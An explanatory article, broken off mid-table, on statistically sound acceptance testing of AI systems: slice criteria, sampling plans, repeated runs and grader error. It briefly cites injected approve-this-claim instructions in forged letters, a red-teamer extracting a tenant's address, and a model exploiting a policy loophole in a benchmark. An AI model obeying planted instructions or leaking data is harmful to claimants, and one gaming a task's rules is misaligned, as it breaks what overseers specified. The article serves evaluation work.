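# Aggregate Scores, Slice-Level Criteria and Adversarial Tests in the Acceptance of AI Systems

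## What an acceptance test for an AI system decides

An acceptance test is a formal test that a buyer, or a developer about to release a product, uses to decide whether to put a system into use or reject it. Software engineers have run such tests for decades, and telephone engineers tested manufactured parts in a similar way in the 1920s. Acceptance testing is harder for AI systems. Assistants and agents that run on large language models (programs that learn to write text from huge amounts of it) take almost any request and can answer it in many acceptable ways, so nobody can list and check every case beforehand. Teams often test a sample of cases instead and report one number, such as 91% of questions answered acceptably. That number can be accurate and still be a poor basis for a decision if the failures fall mostly on one group of users or include a leak of private records.

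### The terms, with one example

Suppose a city benefits office is considering an assistant that answers claimants' questions about housing support. The office tests it on 1,000 questions and finds 910 of the replies acceptable. The 91% acceptance rate is an *aggregate score*, one number that summarises performance over a whole test set, usually as an average. The 60 test questions in Somali form a *slice*, a defined subset of inputs or users, such as one language, one type of task or one category of risk. If only 27 of the Somali replies were acceptable, the acceptance rate would be 45% for that slice and 94% for the other questions, with the aggregate still at 91%.

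The office can guard against that with an *acceptance criterion*, a measurable condition, set before testing, that the system must meet. For instance, the office might require at least 85% of replies to be acceptable in each language it serves. Some failures are serious enough to need a *blocking criterion*, an acceptance criterion whose failure stops the purchase or release regardless of the other results. The office might reject any assistant that shows one claimant another claimant's file, even once during testing.

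The source of the questions also matters. A random draw from last year's enquiries would give a *representative test set*, whose mix of cases matches expected use or can be reweighted to match it. A collection of forged letters, each with a hidden instruction to approve the claim, would be an *adversarial test set*, made of cases that somebody chose or wrote to make the system fail. If a tester posing as a landlord talks the assistant into giving out a tenant's new address and writes down how, the recorded failure is a *red-team finding*, which is a failure that people or programs found by deliberately looking for failures.

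Every score depends on a grader and a harness. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output passes, here perhaps a caseworker who marks replies against the benefit rules. The *harness* is the software that presents the cases, gives the system its tools and records the outputs, such as a script that submits the thousand questions, connects the assistant to the table of benefit rates and saves each reply. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "harness" for the software that lets a model act as an agent, and treats any result as applying to the model and that software together. A buyer who replaces the model or that software after the test is using an untested system.

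### Benchmark, regression test, acceptance test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that many developers share to compare systems. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to computer hardware, where buyers faced an increasingly varied range of machines, and then to the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded a common evaluation for speech-to-text programs. Researchers could then measure small improvements often, and the field moved faster. A benchmark needs no pass mark to rank a system that scores 71 above one that scores 68.

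A regression test checks whether a new version of a system can still do what earlier versions could. Anthropic therefore recommends a pass rate close to 100% and treats any drop as a sign that a change broke something. A system can pass without ever having been fit for the job, because the test compares it only with its earlier versions.

An acceptance test gives a yes-or-no answer about one system for one use. The definition that Wallace (1986), in *An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing*, took from a US federal guideline still applies: "formal testing conducted to determine whether a software system satisfies its acceptance criteria", so that the customer can decide whether to take it. When a customer uses the test to choose among several similar programs, Wallace wrote, the process is "more like a benchmark test". The two kinds of test also overlap in the *Standard Glossary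 of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, which defines a benchmark test as one that compares systems to each other "or to a standard". But ranking five candidates doesn't establish whether any of them is acceptable, since all five could fail the criteria or all five could meet them.

Buyers nonetheless use benchmark scores as acceptance tests, mostly because the scores are free, they exist before the buyer has written any test cases, and developers present them as the natural basis for judging a model. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work in the United States about how they use benchmarks. The interviewees were comfortable ranking models by benchmark, but in product and policy work they often found the scores inadequate for a substantive decision, including scores on tests developed internally.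 A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. Because the sample was small and partly recruited through referrals, the study cannot show how common this reasoning is. The reasoning is still sound, because a model that fails easy general tasks will probably fail the buyer's tasks too, while a model that passes them may still fail the buyer's.

The scores of a system's components can be correct and still differ widely from the performance of the whole product. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the example of PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses that tells blind children who is around them. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had earlier shown over 90% accuracy. On realistic data, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised 10% of them.

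The test material is often at fault as well. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in their *construct validity*, meaning how well they measure what they claim to measure. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises the review, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of cases that happened to be at hand. The benefits office cannot use an average over such cases to estimate how often its own claimants will get a wrong answer, although the average may still rank models well.

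### What the software tradition supplies, and where it runs out

In the classical method, the customer writes requirements, turns each into a numerical criterion, and traces every criterion to test cases. Wallace called phrases such as "fast response time" nebulous and wanted figures, for example one second to clear the screen. She warned that developers may design tests that demonstrate only the features known to work, and told customers to add their own stressful and unusual cases, an early form of adversarial test set.

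Wallace and Cherniavsky (1990), in *Guide to Software Acceptance*, added a ranking of requirements by the consequences of failing them. In their example, two systems must each display information within one second. The buyer may accept a courthouse clerk's system that takes five seconds at full load, but must reject an aircraft weapons display that takes five seconds if the delay could lead to the loss of the aircraft. A product that fails a critical requirement does not qualify, however well it meets the others. Critical requirements are therefore blocking criteria, although the guide does not use that term. Wallace and Cherniavsky also observed that the buyer reads the criteria as describing the worst system that would be acceptable, while the developer reads them as describing the best system to deliver.

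Teams that build on language models still set separate numerical thresholds. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports on an application whose release depended on five: at least 80% of tests were free of issues, 90% of research tests kept the context of the conversation, 95% of safety tests passed, 80% of answers that needed evidence included it, and 95% of responses arrived in under 15 seconds. Separate thresholds are better than a single score, but each quality threshold is itself an average over a category. A 95% safety threshold permits one failure in twenty and counts a clumsy refusal the same as a dangerous instruction.

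The classical method depends on the designer controlling the inputs and knowing the correct outputs. A payroll program, for example, receives hours, rates and tax codes. Even for such a program, nobody can test every combination, and Wallace suggested testing the features that people use most, those whose errors would bring down the whole system, and those that are hardest to program. Testers can also treat ranges of input as equivalent because the same lines of code handle them. If overtime pay is right for 41 hours and for 60, it is very probably right for 50.

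An *open-ended* system does not meet that condition because its inputs are free-form. A claimant may write three misspelt words or paste in a letter from a landlord. A twenty-word message drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words can take 10^60 forms, and although most are nonsense, the meaningful ones are still far too many to list. The tester also cannot rely on equivalent ranges, because a model that explains a rule correctly for one phrasing may get it wrong for the next, and the code does not show where the boundary lies.

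Many different replies can be acceptable, so a test cannot simply compare the reply with a stored answer, and a grader has to judge it. Judging by rules fixed in advance is also difficult, because the system may do something the rules did not cover. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a benchmark task about booking a flight. The test recorded a failure, though Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. An airline might disagree, and anyone who had foreseen the loophole when writing the specification would have had to decide whether the model could use it.

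The same question can also get different replies on different days. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of reliable behaviour. People will also find uses that nobody listed. Because the housing assistant is available and responds, claimants will ask it about an eviction, a residence permit or a violent partner.

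Specification still works for the parts that have definite answers. The office can require that the assistant have no permission to alter case files, and check this with a conventional test. But it has to judge the quality of the replies from a sample.

### Accepting from a sample

Manufacturers had met that problem earlier. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, illustrates it with bullets. An army that tested every bullet would have none left to fire, but if it tested none, it might discover in battle that they were defective. Acceptance sampling predates the Second World War, where NIST places its original use. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Laboratories, had published on it by 1929. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) dated its first concepts to 1924 and described extensive use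 in the telephone system.

An inspector draws a random sample from a lot, a batch of similar pieces from one source, and accepts the lot if the number of defective pieces in the sample does not exceed a number fixed beforehand. In one example, the lot has 1,000 pieces and the buyer will tolerate at most 3% defective. The inspector checks 170 pieces and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective. A lot at the 3% limit then has a one-in-ten chance of being accepted, and a worse lot has a smaller chance. This is the *consumer's risk*, the chance that a test accepts something worse than the stated limit. A factory whose usual output is 0.45% defective faces a 4.2% chance that a normal lot fails. This is the *producer's risk*, the chance that a test rejects something good enough. Checking only 75 pieces and allowing no defects would give the buyer the same protection but raise the factory's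 risk to 28.7%.

In Dodge and Romig's method, the count determines what the inspector does next. They were explicit that it does not serve to "estimate" the quality of the lot. A benchmark score, by contrast, is an estimate with no action attached. Much of the work of turning a score into a decision rule is choosing the limit and the two risks.

They were also wary of averaging over unlike things. They advised inspectors not to combine batches into one lot if differences in materials or methods were likely to make their quality differ, and to sample every layer of an uneven lot in proportion. Where a characteristic was vital and checking every piece was feasible, they thought sampling might not be appropriate at all. All this advice applies to AI systems, but there is no equivalent of the lot itself. A benefits office cannot draw a random sample of next year's questions, because they have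 not been asked yet. Attackers also search for inputs on which an AI system fails, whereas nobody picks the defective lamp out of a crate on purpose.

### The case for the average

Aggregate scores are still useful. They take little work to produce, since they need only one test set and one marking rule, and nobody has to label cases by language or risk. Despite its trouble with PeopleLens, Microsoft still recommends them early in development, when designs change quickly and a team needs fast results. They can also be compared across systems and over time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with asking a model a few questions and forming an impression. Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can rerun them and dispute the result.

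Averages are precise as well. With 1,000 independent cases, chance alone moves the office's 91% by about two percentage points either way, but it can move the Somali figure, with its sixty cases, by about thirteen. Precision of this kind makes an average hard to cherry-pick. Once the test set and the formula are fixed, there is one result. With twenty small slices a vendor can advertise the best, an opponent can publicise the worst, and luck may account for both. (A vendor can still choose which benchmark to report, so the protection holds only if the buyer does the choosing.)

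There is also a moral argument for judging a system by its average score. If every wrong answer does the same harm, the system with the best average on representative cases does the least harm in total. Suppose the office's present telephone service gives wrong answers 15% of the time, and an assistant errs 9% of the time but fails one slice. Rejecting the assistant for that failure would leave more claimants misinformed than accepting it would. The office might do better than either by sending Somali speakers to staff and using the assistant for everyone else.

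The premises of this argument do not always hold. Wrong answers often do unequal harm, the mix of test cases may not match the mix of users, and attackers do not pick their inputs at random. Where the premises fail, the office needs further criteria and should settle them early. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), which discusses tests for dangerous cybersecurity capabilities, advises teams to begin with the decision a test will inform and to agree on thresholds while designing it, since a dispute at the final assessment does far more damage. This advice comes from practitioners and is not backed by an experiment. The paper also notes that a lax test lets a dangerous system through, while an overly strict one blocks useful systems and erodes trust in testing. Decision-makers therefore need evidence on what to require beyond the average, and on whether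 each added requirement catches enough bad systems to justify the good ones it would turn away.

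## The arithmetic of averages and the statistics of testing each slice

An average does limit how badly any one slice can fail, but for a small slice the limit is too loose to protect anyone. To see why, divide the test cases into slices that do not overlap and together cover every case. If slice 1 makes up a share w₁ of the cases and fails at a rate e₁, and so on for the others, the overall failure rate is

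E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

No term in this sum can be negative, so no term can exceed the total. For a slice with share w and failure rate e, w × e is therefore at most E, and

e ≤ E / w (or 1, if E / w is greater than 1).

A slice reaches this bound when it contains all the failures. In the benefits office's test, the overall failure rate was 9% and Somali questions made up 6% of the cases. E / w is 1.5, so the bound is 1, and the assistant could have scored 91% with every Somali reply wrong. The bound also holds for overlapping slices, such as Somali speakers and pensioners, because no slice can contain more failures than the whole test.

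In principle, a buyer could use the bound to protect a slice by limiting only the average failure rate. To guarantee that a 4% slice fails no more than 10% of the time, the buyer would have to require an overall failure rate of 0.4% or less. The buyer would then reject many systems that serve the slice well.

An average can also improve while a slice gets worse. Suppose a first release fails on 40% of the requests in a slice that makes up 4% of all requests, and on 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.04 × 40% + 0.96 × 2%, or 3.52%. A second release fails on 60% of the slice and 1% of the rest, for an overall rate of 3.36%. In 100,000 requests, the second release has 960 fewer failures outside the slice and 800 more inside it. Since the rest of the traffic is 24 times as large as the slice, a one-point improvement there can offset a 24-point decline in the slice.

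In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) warn that large subsets can dominate a measure computed over a whole set of tissue images. They cite performance gaps of more than 20% between subsets, and recommend evaluating each relevant subset separately, with enough images in each for a meaningful result.

### Simpson's paradox

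In the example of the two releases, the slice got worse and everything else got better. In Simpson's paradox, the average moves in the opposite direction from every slice. Suppose the office's old assistant fails on 5% of simple questions and 30% of complicated ones, while the new assistant fails on 4% and 25%. The new one is better at both. But suppose the office tested the old assistant on a set with 90% simple questions, and later tested the new one on equal numbers of simple and complicated questions. The overall failure rate would be 7.5% for the old assistant and 14.5% for the new one. On the old mix, the new assistant would have failed 6.1% of the time.

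The reversal can happen only if the two systems are tested on different mixes of cases. When the mix is the same, the difference between their averages is the sum of each slice's change multiplied by its share of the cases. If every slice improves, the average must improve too, so running both versions on the same cases rules the paradox out.

A difference in the mix of questions can mislead an office that compares results from live use, where a cautious manager may have given the new assistant only the straightforward enquiries. The same risk arises when the office compares a vendor's figure from one test set with its own figure from another. The usual remedy is to measure each slice and reweight the results to a common mix, but this corrects only for differences that somebody recorded. If the complicated questions in the second set were harder than those in the first, reweighting by "simple"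 and "complicated" will not correct for that.

### Which average to use

The overall rate in these examples is a *micro-average*, which gives every case equal weight. A *macro-average* gives every slice equal weight, however few cases it has. A *worst-slice score* uses only the slice with the highest failure rate, and a *harm-weighted score* multiplies each failure by an estimate of the damage it does. These measures do not all rank the same release as better.

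| Score | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-average failure rate | 3.52% | 3.36% |
| Macro-average failure rate | 21% | 30.5% |
| Worst-slice failure rate | 40% | 60% |
| Harm per 1,000 requests, if a failure in the slice counts ten times | 179 | 250 |

The micro-average estimates how often a randomly chosen request will go wrong, so it is the right figure for planning how many complaints to expect. The macro-average gives small slices as much weight as large ones, but it depends on how somebody drew the slices. If the office split its English questions into ten topics and left Somali as one slice, Somali would count for an eleventh of the score instead of half, even though every reply stayed the same.

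A worst-slice score cannot hide a failing slice that is labelled in the test, but it is sensitive to chance. If twenty slices of 60 cases each all have a true failure rate of 5%, the probability that at least one shows a failure rate of 10% or more is about 81%. Adding slices therefore tends to make the worst result look worse, even if the system stays the same.

Harm weights make the value judgement explicit. For these two releases, the ranking reverses once a failure in the slice does more than 1.2 times the damage of a failure elsewhere, so the case for the second release depends on the harms being almost equal. The weights are still somebody's estimates, and a harm-weighted score is still an average, so enough small gains can offset a disaster. The score is useful for choosing between systems that have already met their blocking criteria, but it is a poor substitute for those criteria.

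### How many cases a slice needs

A separate criterion for each slice avoids the trade-offs inside an average, at the price of a larger test. The simplest rule accepts a slice if none of its cases fails. If the slice truly fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the consumer's risk at 5%, the office sets p to the highest rate it will tolerate, requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, and solves for n:

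n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

A 5% limit needs 59 cases, a 1% limit needs 299 and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. For small p, n is close to 3 / p. This gives the *rule of three*: after n cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 / n.

Public benchmarks for AI safety are often too small to reliably detect the failure rates that matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand. The model would have a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a similar set. Even on the largest set in the review, with 2,100 prompts, its chance of passing every prompt would not fall below 5%. Passing all 520 prompts does support an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate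 of harmful replies, which developers could report without further testing. All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent draws from the requests the rate is meant to describe, which is doubtful for a list that researchers wrote by hand.

A test that finds no failures also cannot show improvement. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failure, either before or after further training on safe examples, so the counts could not show whether the training had made failures rarer. The paper proposes changing the model so that the failure becomes common, measuring its rate in the changed model, and extrapolating back to the original. An acceptance test could use such an estimate as supporting evidence, but unlike a direct count, the estimate depends on the extrapolation being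 right.

Random sampling takes many cases to test small slices. A 4% slice will supply 299 cases only if the whole test has about 7,500. Sampling each slice separately until it has enough cases, then reweighting the results to get the overall rate, takes fewer cases. Twenty slices need 5,980 cases in total at 299 each, or 1,180 at 59 each.

Many real test sets fall far short of this. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans a test of translation into two Namibian languages, with eleven slices for known difficulties such as negation and forms of politeness. Each slice will have about nine items in the portion that developers agree not to look at, which he calls a working minimum for comparing slices. He scores translations on a continuous scale, which gives more information per item than pass or fail, and he does not treat the slice scores as headline results. Nine items would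 be close to useless for a pass-or-fail criterion, because nine passes out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate of 28%.

### Intervals and the two risks

When some cases fail, an *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true failure rates that fit the count. At its upper end, there is a 2.5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer, and at its lower end, a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts a margin around the observed rate, is unreliable for small counts. For example, it gives a margin of zero when no cases fail.

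*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, reports such intervals. Human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases across all models, a rate of 3.61% with an interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. For Claude alone they found 3 in 90, a rate of 3.33% with an interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. The observed rates are nearly the same, but the smaller sample is consistent with a true rate almost three times the observed one.

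Suppose the limit were 5%. Three failures in 90 do not establish whether the true failure rate is above or below it. A buyer who accepts a system unless the evidence shows that it exceeds the limit would accept this one, while a buyer who requires evidence that it meets the limit would reject it. The acceptance criterion therefore has to state which rule applies. For serious harms, it should require evidence that the rate is below the limit. Otherwise a vendor gains by supplying a small test, because a small test rarely shows that a system exceeds the limit, even when it does.

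A plan that tests a larger sample and allows a few failures rejects fewer good products than a zero-failure rule, as in Dodge and Romig's example. All the plans below have a consumer's risk of about 5% for a slice that truly fails 5% of the time, but they differ widely in how often they reject a good slice, one that fails 1% of the time.

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of rejecting a slice that truly fails 1% |
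|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 13% |
| 153 | 3 | 7% |

The right-hand column shows the producer's risk. With 59 cases, a slice whose failure rate is one-fifth of the limit fails the test almost half the time. With 153 cases, that slice nearly always passes, and the buyer has the same protection.

To choose a plan, the office needs two failure rates, one that it wants to reject and a lower one that it wants to accept. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values between 1% and 20% for both the risk of wrongly accepting and the risk of wrongly rejecting. It recommends plotting the chance of acceptance against the true failure rate, which gives the operating characteristic curve. It also describes sequential plans, in which the inspector decides after each item whether to accept, reject or continue. These usually need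 fewer cases, so they would suit tests in which experts must mark every reply.

A sequential plan fixes its stopping rule in advance, unlike repeating a test until the system passes. If a vendor submits a bad system five times and each test has a 5% consumer's risk, the system has about a 23% chance of passing at least once. Developers can also adapt to test cases that are reused, so Homeyer and colleagues hold that a test set may be used only once, to evaluate a finished product.

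### Two problems with testing many slices

A rule that accepts a system only if every slice passes does not need a correction for multiple testing to protect the buyer. Statistics courses teach that running many tests requires such a correction, usually a stricter threshold for each test, but whether an acceptance test needs one depends on what happens after a single error.

Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for products that have to meet several standards. His example was upholstery fabric, with nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. If the fabric is unacceptable, it fails at least one standard, say flammability. It must pass every test to be accepted, and its chance of passing the flammability test is at most 5%. Adding tests can only lower the chance of acceptance. The tests do not have to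 be independent for this argument to hold. Under certain conditions, Berger's rule also has the lowest producer's risk within a broad class of rules.

(Berger counts accepting a bad product as a Type I error, while NIST counts it as a Type II error. An evaluation report that promises a low Type I error should make clear whether it protects the buyer or the supplier.)

Berger's guarantee covers only the criteria that the buyer set beforehand. It no longer applies if the office drops a slice after seeing it fail, or merges it with a better one. The 5% is the chance that a bad system passes, which differs from the chance that a system that passed is bad. With the same test, an office that sees mostly bad systems will have a larger share of bad ones among those it accepts than an office that sees mostly good systems.

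This protection also leads the office to reject good systems. A system that fails 0.01% of the time in each of 20 slices is a hundred times better than a 1% limit requires. It passes a 299-case zero-failure test on any one slice about 97% of the time, but it passes all 20 only about 55% of the time, assuming the slices are independent. The office would therefore reject it almost half the time.

Allowing one failure per slice nearly removes the problem. With a 1% limit and a 5% consumer's risk, this plan needs 473 cases per slice, or 9,460 in all. That is 58% more cases, but the chance of rejecting the same system (the producer's risk) falls from 45% to about 2%. The office can't use this plan where even one failure is unacceptable, such as the leak of another claimant's file. It must investigate any such failure, however many cases it tests.

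Searching for regressions creates the opposite problem. Suppose a team compares a new version with the old one in 40 independent slices and raises an alarm whenever a difference is significant at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A single false alarm is enough to produce the wrong conclusion here, so a correction makes sense. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a difference in any slice would have to be significant at the 0.125% level to raise an alarm.

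*PresenceBench* shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. A version of the assistant with added instructions for adapting to the user had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, against 1 in 72 for the plain version. Taken alone, this difference had a p-value of 0.116, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time if the instructions had no effect. Correcting for the other safety comparisons raised the p-value to 0.579. The paper reasonably does not claim that the instructions made the assistant less safe. But the test did not show that they were safe either, because the interval for the difference ran from 0.6 percentage points in their favour to 15.7 against them.

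Correction thus makes real regressions harder to detect, and a missed regression harms users. A practical compromise is to leave the first search uncorrected and retest every slice it flags on fresh cases. With 40 unchanged slices, the first search would raise about two false alarms on average, and few would recur in the retest. Fresh cases are also essential for testing any slice found by searching the results for clusters of failures.

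### Borrowing strength from other slices

Some slices will never have 299 cases, or even 59. An office may receive only twenty questions a year in Tigrinya. It could judge the slice on those twenty alone, or ignore the language and use the overall rate. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that combines the slice's result with those of the other slices. The fewer cases the slice has, the further its estimate moves toward the general average.

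A simple version adds imaginary cases to every slice. Suppose the other slices typically fail about 4% of the time and are so alike that their results deserve the weight of 100 cases. The estimate for each slice is then

(failures + 4) / (cases + 100).

A slice with no failures in 20 cases gets an estimated failure rate of 3.3%, which is more believable than zero. A slice with 160 failures in 400 cases gets 33%, fairly close to its observed 40%. In a *multilevel model*, each slice has its own level of performance drawn from a common distribution, and the data determine how strongly to pool. If the slices vary a lot, the model pools less.

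The method assumes that the slices are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results nobody had a reason to expect a particular slice to differ from the others. That is plausible for twenty housing topics in English, but much less so when one of the slices is a language that hardly appears in the AI model's training text. An analyst who anticipates such differences can account for them in the statistical model, for example by including the amount of text available in each language.

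When the assumption fails, pooling can hide the slice that the test was meant to find. Suppose 8 of the 20 Tigrinya questions fail. The observed rate is 40%, and the exact interval runs from 19% to 64%. The formula gives (8 + 4) / (20 + 100), or 10%, with a range of roughly 5% to 16%. If the limit were 15%, the slice would pass on the pooled estimate, even though the whole exact interval lies above the limit. A model that learned the strength of pooling from the data might do better, though one odd slice among many similar ones would not change that strength much.

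NIST has promoted multilevel models for AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, apply them to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish a language model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An acceptance test needs to estimate the second, since the office cares about next year's claimants. That estimate is more uncertain because the test questions are themselves a sample. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

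When the model's assumptions hold, its estimates are similar to simple averages but have narrower intervals. It makes more assumptions than simple averaging does, some of which the analyst can check. In the published examples, the varying effects are for individual questions, which the model rates by difficulty. Giving each slice its own effect is a natural extension, but the NIST results do not show how well this would protect small or unusual slices.

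Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to collect more cases and for describing many small slices without overreacting to noise. They should not be the only evidence that a slice meets a blocking criterion. The report should print the raw count next to the pooled figure, so readers see "8 of 20" as well as "10%".

### Repeated runs

Because a model's replies vary, the number of runs matters as well as the number of questions. If runs are independent, an assistant that succeeds in 90% of them has only about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

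The condition matters because a 90% success rate can also come from a system that answers the same 90% of questions correctly every time and always gets the rest wrong. With that system, 90% of questions would receive eight good answers in a row. It needs different repairs from the first system, because it has a specific gap that somebody can find, while the first is unreliable everywhere. The two systems can't be distinguished by a test that runs each question once, because they have the same average.

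Real systems seem to lie somewhere in between. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports tests that gave each safety prompt to a model three times. 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times. The 81.7% may also include some unstable prompts, because a prompt that fails in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of passing all three.

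The number of repeats needed depends on what the office wants to know. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority result over 20 runs with different random seeds and settings. One run agreed with the majority for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs agreed for 95%. The paper recommends at least three runs. But a majority is the wrong standard for a serious harm, because a prompt that produces a dangerous reply in 6 of 20 runs would still count as safe. For blocking criteria, it makes more sense to count every run that fails.

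If the office runs 60 Somali questions five times each, it has 300 results but far less information than 300 separate questions would give. A standard approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent results by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per question and r is the correlation between runs of the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 results are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and if every question always gives the same result, they are equivalent to 60. Using 300 in the zero-failure formula would therefore overstate the evidence. The same applies to five rewordings of one question, or to fifty questions from a single claimant.

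Multilevel models can separate variation between runs of the same question from variation between questions. In NIST's summary, a set of language models averaged about 83% both on a task about reading simple tables and on a task about recognising invalid arguments. The language models were more consistent from run to run on individual table questions, but the table questions differed more from one another. Extra runs would therefore help more on the argument task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

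### Errors by the grader

The calculations so far assume that every pass or fail grade is correct. Graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, the mistakes can outnumber the failures. Suppose 1% of replies fail, and a grader model detects 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 2% of the good replies. Of 10,000 replies, 100 fail, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good replies. The observed failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

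On a poor slice, the same grader errs in the other direction, reporting a 37% failure rate when 40% of the replies truly fail. Grader error therefore narrows the apparent gap between good and poor slices, which slice criteria are meant to detect.

If the office knows the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, it can work back from the observed rate q to the true one:

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

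In the example, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives 1% again. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for diagnostic tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The two rates are estimated from a calibration set of replies marked by both people and the grader, and the final interval has to include the uncertainty from this set. In one of the paper's examples, with a fairly inaccurate grader, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 calibration replies, even if the grader marks unlimited test replies.

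The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the false-alarm rate in the example were really 1.5% while the office believed it was 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.4% instead of 1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined graders for agents that carry out transactions, describes a grader that reported no failures in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so no correction can recover the missing failures.

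An acceptance test can adjust its limit instead of estimating the true failure rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on true failures into a limit on flagged ones. With the grader above, a 5% limit becomes 2% + 88% × 5%, or 6.4%. They then lower it to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 replies, and its error rates were estimated from 500 replies by an earlier version of the system, 25 of which caseworkers judged to be failures. By their formula, the office should accept the system only if the grader flags less than about 5.2% of replies, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.6%. If the office knew the grader's error rates exactly, it could accept any flagged rate below 6.0%.

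Most of the lost precision comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If caseworkers instead marked 500 replies from the new version, with no model grader, the office could accept up to 16 failures, or 3.2%. The 10,000 machine-marked replies therefore improve on this only slightly. Feng and colleagues also find that machine grading beats a small human-marked test only when the grader is good enough.

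The 2% false-alarm rate would make a zero-failure criterion unusable, because a perfect system would get through 299 cases without a flag only about once in 400 attempts. People therefore need to check each flagged reply. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the failures that the grader missed, so the office needs more cases to make up for them. With a 90% detection rate, a 1% limit takes 332 cases instead of 299. With a 20% detection rate, it would take 1,497.

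Researchers disagree about whether an office can use one calibration set for all its slices. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the test replies differ from the calibration replies, provided that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether a reply is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when those mistakes depend on something else. He compared two language models on biology questions and found that the graders were much worse at telling right from wrong answers for one of the models. Sharing a calibration set between the two could make the better model appear clearly worse.

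The algebra Fiedler used to compare models also applies to slices. A grader that reads English well may miss errors in Somali. If it detects 90% of failures in English and 50% in Somali, with 2% false alarms in both, a true Somali failure rate of 10% will appear as 6.8%. Correcting that result with the English figures lowers it further, to about 5.5%. The office would need people who read Somali to mark enough replies to measure the grader's accuracy in that language. For a small slice, they might as well mark the whole test.

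## Audits that broke overall scores down by group

A system can score well on average and still fail badly on one slice. To find out whether this happens in real products, researchers have run finished systems on labelled cases and scored each slice separately, in studies often called *audits*. The two best-known audits, from 2018 and 2019, predate today's language models, and both examined programs that classify images.

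### Face analysis by skin type and sex

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. Dividing these two groups by sex gave four slices. The table shows the percentage of people that each service misclassified in spring 2017.

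| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
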